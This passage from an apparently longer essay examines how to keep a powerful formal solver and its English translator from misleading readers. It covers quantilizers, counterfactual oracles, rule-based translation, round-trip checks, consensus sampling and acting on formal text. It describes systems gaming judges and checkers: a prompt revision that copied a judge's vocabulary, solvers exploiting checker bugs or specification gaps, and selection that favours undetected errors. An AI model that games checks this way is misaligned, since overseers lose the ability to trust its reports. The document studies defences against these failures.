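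This rule has to cover more than the solver's parameters. Wahi describes a production system in which developers revised a language model's prompt, but not the model itself, to raise its pass rate with an automated judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Feedback could likewise influence a frozen solver if developers adjust its search settings or saved library of lemmas after reading translations.

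Strict isolation also has drawbacks. A formal score can't fully express what makes a design understandable, so a solver that gets no feedback from readers has no incentive to avoid strange outputs. Its reward also depends entirely on the checker. If the checker has a bug that makes it accept a false theorem, a strong search may find the bug, and a faithful translation will then report a falsehood.

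Some questions, such as how much traffic a new bridge will carry, are settled by observation instead of proof. A forecast can influence its own outcome, because drivers may avoid a bridge if they expect it to be crowded. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* removes this incentive. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is

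*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true outcome and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true expectation. One example is minus the squared error. Since only unread answers earn anything, the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions remained wrong because publishing them changed the profits. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people saw the network's prediction of 6.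 The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the user has to judge how different the real outcome will be.

The design also needs outcomes that a machine can measure without anyone reading the answer. If developers erase one answer in a hundred, they get one training example for every hundred questions. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they would have to give the treatment after an erasure without knowing the prediction. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second one.

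*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) modifies the design so that erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning. The system chooses its answer as if nobody will read it, and no real answer has to be thrown away. The safeguard then depends on developers building that planning model correctly.

Counterfactual oracles add little for purely formal problems. A proof is valid whether or not anyone reads it, so the checker's reward already doesn't depend on readers. The counterfactual design becomes useful when the solver's score includes a forecast or a measurement that people could influence.

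### Which routes stay open

The measures work on different routes into the failure region, so developers can combine them.

| Measure | Selection by formal score | Choice among equivalent forms | Learning from readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Limited to a factor of 1/*q* | Limited to a factor of 1/*q* | Limited to a factor of 1/*q* while the base distribution stays fixed |
| Canonical form | Open | Closed where the program recognizes the equivalence | Partly closed |
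| Fixed list of checked answers | Closed | Closed | Can't cause mistranslation, but can favour wrong answers |
| Theorem without its proof | Open for the statement, closed for the proof | Open for the statement, closed for the proof | Open for the statement, closed for the proof |
| Reward from the checker alone | Open | Open, but nothing rewards choosing a misleading form | Closed, unless developers redesign the solver after reading translations |

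None of these measures makes an unfamiliar design resemble the ones on which developers tested the translator. In the earlier example, the translator calls a weighted sum of stresses "the total stress". A solver with no feedback can invent that quantity, and a canonical form would still include it. Leaving out the proof wouldn't help, because the quantity would also appear in the theorem. A quantilizer would rarely deliver it if the base distribution seldom produced such quantities, and a fixed list would exclude it. But both would also withhold new ideas that the translator could have explained correctly.

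## Making or checking the translation so that errors are caught

The measures so far restrict the solver and leave the translator unchanged. Developers can also replace the translator with a program that follows written rules, check each description before anyone reads it, withhold doubtful descriptions, or base fewer actions on the descriptions.

### Translating by fixed rules

Ranta's system, Informath, turns formal mathematics into English, French, German and Swedish with a grammar instead of a language model. It starts from Dedukti, a very small logical language that serves as a hub between proof systems. Other developers' programs convert Lean, Agda and Rocq code into Dedukti. A symbol table gives each formal name a wording, such as the adjective "odd" for `odd`, and Informath builds a syntax tree that covers every part of the formula. The grammar then turns the tree into sentences.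 The earlier theorem about odd and even numbers comes out like this:

| Dedukti | English |
|---|---|
| `(a : Elem Int) -> (c : Elem Int)` | Let *a* and *c* be integers. |
| `Proof (and (odd a) (odd c))` | Assume that *a* and *c* are odd. |
| `Proof (forall Int (b => even (plus (times a b) (times b c))))` | Then *ab* + *bc* is even for all integers *b*. |

Rewriting rules make the text less stiff, for example by merging "*a* is odd and *c* is odd" into "*a* and *c* are odd". Informath often produces thousands of variants and ranks them by length, complexity and the number of ways to parse them. Ranta requires every variant to convert back to the original tree, which rules out a variant that drops the assumption about *a* and *c*.

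A wrong entry in the symbol table can still mislead readers. One sample entry in Ranta's paper has the wording "X is congruent to Y modulo X", presumably a typo for "modulo Z". It would turn the statement that 17 and 5 are congruent modulo 12 into "17 is congruent to 5 modulo 17". Informath checks that the number and types of arguments match, which might catch this mistake. But an entry that swapped the two numbers in "X divides Y" would pass this check and reverse every statement about divisibility.

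Ambiguity is harder to remove. When Ranta asked readers about sentences like "every number is not even", some took it to mean that not every number is even, and others that no number is. Informath avoids this wording. It also handles sentences with several quantifiers cautiously, since they can leave it unclear whether there is one restart procedure per fault or one for all faults.

Some accurate translations are too long to be useful. Formalizing a proof makes it 10 to 20 times as long, so Ranta estimates that translating it back should remove at least 90 per cent of the text. Informath can't do this yet, because its treatment of proofs is unfinished. Automatic conversion into Dedukti can also inflate code, and in a case study on homotopy type theory it inflated the Agda code so much that the author converted it by hand. Ranta gives no error rate for Informath.

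The main advantage of fixed rules is that people can trace a bad sentence back to a syntax tree, and from there to a table entry or a rule. Correcting the entry corrects every sentence that uses it, whereas a neural translator has no such entry to correct.

Strong search can still amplify an error in a rule-based translator. If a wrong lexicon entry affects 1 in 10,000 test statements but half of the solver's outputs, the failure rate rises from 0.01 to 50 per cent. However, experts could review all of Informath's lexicon of about 4,000 words, whereas nobody can review every sentence that a language model might write.

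New definitions cause more trouble because someone has to choose their wording. Ranta suggests that a language model could write the table entries while it builds the proof, and that people should then check them. The model might still call the solver's weighted sum of stresses "the total stress", but a reviewer would see that name next to the formal definition before it appeared in any report, and could have the program spell out the sum instead.

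In Hattrori and colleagues' hybrid method, rules choose a template and the language model fills it in. More than 80 per cent of the descriptions had no defects with templates, compared with about half without them.

A translator could write its reports in a *controlled natural language*, such as the restricted English that Naproche accepts for mathematical text. A formal grammar defines the language, and a program converts the text into logic much as a compiler converts source code. Developers could therefore recover a report's formal meaning without a second language model. Readers might still interpret a sentence differently from the program. For example, a grammar can stipulate that "and" binds more tightly than "or", but many readers won't know this.

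### Translating back and comparing

If the translator writes ordinary English, a second model can turn its prose back into formal language. A prover then tries to show that the result is equivalent to the solver's original, and the reader gets the prose only if the prover succeeds.

Suppose the translator gets 0.1 per cent of outputs wrong and the check misses 5 per cent of those errors. Only 0.005 per cent of outputs, or 1 in 20,000, would then pass the check with a wrong description.

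Karia and colleagues, who used this loop to grade language models, give a formula for the errors it misses:

(1 − *p*_I) × (1 − *p*_A) × *p*_H.

Here *p*_I is the probability that the model translates correctly into English, *p*_A the probability that it translates back correctly, and *p*_H the probability that a faulty translation back happens to restore the original meaning. If these are 99.9, 95 and 10 per cent, the check misses an error in 5 of every million outputs.

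The probabilities can be multiplied only if the two mistakes are independent, and models trained on similar text may share habits that make one mistake cancel the other. Suppose the translator describes the weighted sum as "the total stress". To write formal text that a prover can compare with the original, the second model needs a list of the solver's formal names. Only one quantity on that list combines stresses, so the model maps "the total stress" back to it. The two formal versions match exactly, although a human reader would have misunderstood the report.

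The second model might also repair a mistake in the prose. For example, if the prose contains the false statement that *ab* + *bc* is even for all integers, the model may restore the missing assumption. Small theorem provers similarly changed altered competition problems back to the familiar versions.

Selection can favour the errors that the check misses. Suppose the check always catches dropped conditions but never catches misleading names for new quantities, which account for the 0.005 per cent error rate in the earlier example's test. Tests rarely include new quantities, but a strong solver might introduce one in 40 per cent of its outputs. If the translator misnames one in ten of them, 4 per cent of the reports will be wrong and still pass the check, which is 800 times the rate in the test.

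The worst-case limits support the same conclusion. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, picking the best of 10,000 outputs could produce a wrong report almost every time. The check lowers that limit to 39 per cent, a real improvement but still far above 0.005 per cent.

Retrying after a failed check makes it more likely that a wrong description will reach the reader. If the translator always misdescribes a particular output and the check has a 5 per cent chance of missing the error each time, the chance that a wrong description passes within three attempts is about 14 per cent. If the system keeps trying until a description passes, the reader will eventually get a wrong one. Training the solver to produce outputs that pass has a similar effect, because it rewards undetected errors as much as correct descriptions.

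### What the prover has to prove

Logical equivalence can be too weak a test of whether a theorem has been translated correctly. Lean can prove that "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes", because it can prove each statement separately. The solver's theorem already has a proof, so if the prose describes a different true theorem, a powerful prover could prove the two equivalent without finding any connection between their meanings.

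*ProofBridge* (2025) limits this problem by allowing only certain proof techniques. *Beyond Compilation* used a check that requires a proof of each statement from the other and confirms that each proof uses its starting statement. The check certified only 113 of 183 pairs of Lean statements, although the statements in each pair came from the same textbook sentence and had passed two model judges. It certified all 46 pairs whose statements used the same encoding, but only 67 of the 137 pairs whose encodings differed. A check strict enough to reject unrelated truths may therefore reject many good translations.

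The difficulty is smaller for a specification that a design may or may not meet. Two specifications are equivalent only if they accept exactly the same designs, so a prover can't show that they're equivalent by proving each one separately.

The starting point of the loop also matters. *ITPEval* (2026) gives an example that began with an English problem about logarithms. The English didn't specify the type of number, and the model wrote a version with real numbers, whereas the reference version in Lean used natural numbers. Translating the model's version into English and back changed nothing, so the loop looked stable. Starting from the natural-number version could have exposed the change.

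For safety, it matters most that the solver's formal theorem implies its prose translation. If the prose overstates the theorem, someone could rely on it to build an unsafe bridge, whereas understating the theorem wastes some of the solver's work. An audit in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) applies a similar standard to Lean versions of textbook statements. It normally gives the lowest score to a Lean statement that doesn't imply the original, but accepts one that is stronger.

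### How tested round trips perform

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a loop of this kind on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. A model formalized each rule, described the result in English and formalized that description. The automatic prover Z3 then compared the two formal versions. When they differed, a model diagnosed which step had lost the meaning and redid the work from that step, up to three times.

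| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | After repair | After repair, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Many of the failures probably came from the check itself. When Claude diagnosed its own work on the traffic rules, it blamed the English description 21 per cent of the time and the translation back into logic 55 per cent of the time. These diagnoses are uncertain, since a human annotator agreed with only 7 of 11, but they suggest that the check would reject many accurate descriptions.

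Passing did not guarantee accuracy either. A separate language model compared each original rule with its English reconstruction and found a contradiction or no clear relation for about 16 per cent of the rules that passed and 29 per cent of those that failed. Amrollahi and colleagues caution that this model is unreliable on legal text. In a small human evaluation, 1 of 14 formalizations that passed had a minor flaw, compared with 3 of 11 that failed.

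The published counts don't show that repair favoured shared errors, which was a risk because repair stops as soon as the check passes. Across the four combinations in the table, repair by the original model raised the number of passing rules from 258 to 378, while the apparent drift rate among them stayed at 15 per cent. But three rounds of repair are a very weak search compared with a superhuman solver's.

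For 26 of the rules, no repair method worked. Common difficulties included exceptions, nested conditions and thresholds that depend on another variable. A bridge specification could easily contain all three, including a threshold such as a wind limit that falls as traffic gets heavier.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method without a prover. One model describes a formal statement in English without seeing the request behind it, and another compares the description with the request. The benchmark contains 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts, many with planted errors. The method caught 88.4 per cent of the faulty Lean statements and 94.5 per cent of the faulty contracts in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. It also rejected 8 to 22 per cent of the faithful texts, depending on the language.

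When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the request instead of hiding it, the share of faulty texts caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The equivalent precaution for the solver's reports is to hide the original formal output from the model that translates the prose back.

The advantage of round trips may shrink as models improve. The strongest judge that Amster and colleagues tested did about as well comparing the request and the formal text directly as it did with a round trip, when given the same list of harmless rewrites. They also cite an earlier experiment with DeepSeek-V3 in which a round trip did worse than direct comparison. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that round trips don't always reliably indicate accuracy. Its method instead checks whether each clause of one text has a counterpart in the other, which seems well suited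 to catching dropped conditions.

### Declining unfamiliar outputs

A translator could refuse to describe outputs that differ too much from those it was tested on. If it detected such outputs perfectly, the failure rate measured in testing would be a much better guide to how often the descriptions it did provide were wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured how well language models recognize the formal outputs that they will misdescribe. Amrollahi and colleagues' human evaluation gives a rough idea of how many good outputs a cautious system would withhold. Withholding the 11 formalizations that failed the round trip would have removed three of the four flawed ones, along with eight good ones. The evaluation judged translation into logic, so it is only indirect evidence about translation out of it.

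Even an accurate detector of unfamiliar outputs may not be enough if most outputs are unfamiliar. Suppose 90 per cent of the solver's outputs are unfamiliar, and the translator gets 5 per cent of those wrong but only 0.01 per cent of the familiar ones. Suppose also that the detector flags 99 per cent of the unfamiliar outputs and 5 per cent of the familiar ones, and that flagged outputs are left untranslated. The translator then describes only about 10 per cent of all outputs, and 0.44 per cent of its descriptions are wrong, 44 times the rate for familiar outputs. If the detector flags only 90 per cent of the unfamiliar outputs, the error rate rises to 2.4 per cent.

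Some dangerous outputs also closely resemble the translator's training text. For example, a statement might differ from a famous theorem in only one symbol. A detector that measures resemblance would probably accept it, and the translator might then describe the famous theorem instead of the statement it was given.

A translator that declines to translate some outputs is selecting among them, as a formal checker does when it rejects some. If it accepts 1 output in 100, wrong descriptions could be up to 100 times as common among the accepted outputs as among all outputs. If developers train the solver on the refusals, each refusal also gives the solver information about the translator.

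The outputs that the translator declines are likely to be the ones people built the solver to produce. Experts could study them in formal language, but then people could use only as many as the experts had time to study. Developers would also be under pressure to relax the detector, and an error-free test on familiar outputs wouldn't show how far they could safely relax it.

### Requiring several translators to agree

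Two translators that each get 0.1 per cent of outputs wrong would both fail on only one output in a million if their errors were independent. Now suppose all their errors fall within the hardest 1 per cent of outputs, where each translator independently fails 10 per cent of the time. Each still has an overall error rate of 0.1 per cent, but both now fail on one output in 10,000. If the solver produces only hard outputs, both fail on 1 per cent of them. Comparing the two translations would catch the errors if they differed, but similar models may well make the same mistake. *Beyond Compilation* gives this reason for not treating agreement between its two model judges as independent confirmation.

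*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that combines models without knowing which ones are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples an answer from it, and computes the probability each model assigns to that answer. It releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where *s* is the number of models assumed to be safe. If it has not released an answer after *R* rounds, it abstains.

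Suppose three translators would write an accurate sentence with probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 per cent, and a misleading one with probabilities of 30, 0.1 and 0.1 per cent. With *s* = 2, each round releases the accurate sentence 45 per cent of the time and the misleading one 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the misleading sentence if the first translator worked alone.

Over *R* rounds, the probability of releasing a wrong description is at most *R* times the average error rate of the *s* safest translators. This bound depends on their error rates on the particular output, which can be much higher than their rates in tests. If all three translators gave the misleading sentence a probability of 30 per cent, each round would release it 30 per cent of the time. Selection can therefore defeat the method by favouring outputs that most translators misread.

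Abstention could also be very common. If the translators' distributions overlap by 1 per cent, ten rounds end in abstention 90 per cent of the time. The overlap would be far smaller for long reports, since two translators rarely choose the same words for several paragraphs. Developers would probably have to compare meanings instead of exact texts, which requires another fallible check.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always gives an answer. If every round fails, it chooses among the rejected candidates using a rule designed to limit the influence of untrustworthy models. That may suit a chatbot, but disagreement about a bridge report is useful information, so it seems better to send the report to an engineer.

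### Acting on the formal text

Developers can also base every automatic action on the checked formal text and use prose only to explain it. Besides sending the solver's drawings straight to the factory, they could have a controller close the bridge whenever the wind exceeds the limit in the theorem. The bridge would then close even if the translator left the wind limit out of its report.

Lean already enforces this kind of rule within mathematics. Anyone applying the theorem about *ab* + *bc* in a later proof has to show that *a* and *c* are odd, whatever an English summary claims.

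This arrangement doesn't protect decisions that people base on the prose. A city council that reads a report that omits the wind limit might choose the bridge for a gorge where the wind exceeds the limit 60 days a year. The controller would close the bridge on those days, so nobody would be hurt, but the council would have bought the wrong bridge. If the theorem instead assumes that the foundations stand on bedrock, there may be no sensor to detect that they actually stand on clay.

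Guo and colleagues' tutoring system shows how hard it is to avoid relying on prose. They argue that students can trust the feedback only after confirming that the system formalized the reasoning the students intended. The interface puts the Lean code in an optional panel, but students who can't read Lean have to confirm this from the English version.

Engineers could move more of the decision into formal language. Before the search, they could require the bridge to stay open in winds of up to 150 kilometres an hour, and the checker would reject any design whose theorem didn't cover such winds. Then an omission in the prose couldn't lead the council to accept a lower limit.

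The formal requirement would have to be right, though. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting specification that requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the original items, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. All 182 faulty Dafny examples in their benchmark passed verification. A strong solver could exploit a similar gap in a bridge specification, and the factory would then build the flawed design because it met the specification.

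Engineers can only write requirements for dangers they have thought of. For a new kind of bridge, they might need an accurate description of the design to learn what else to require.
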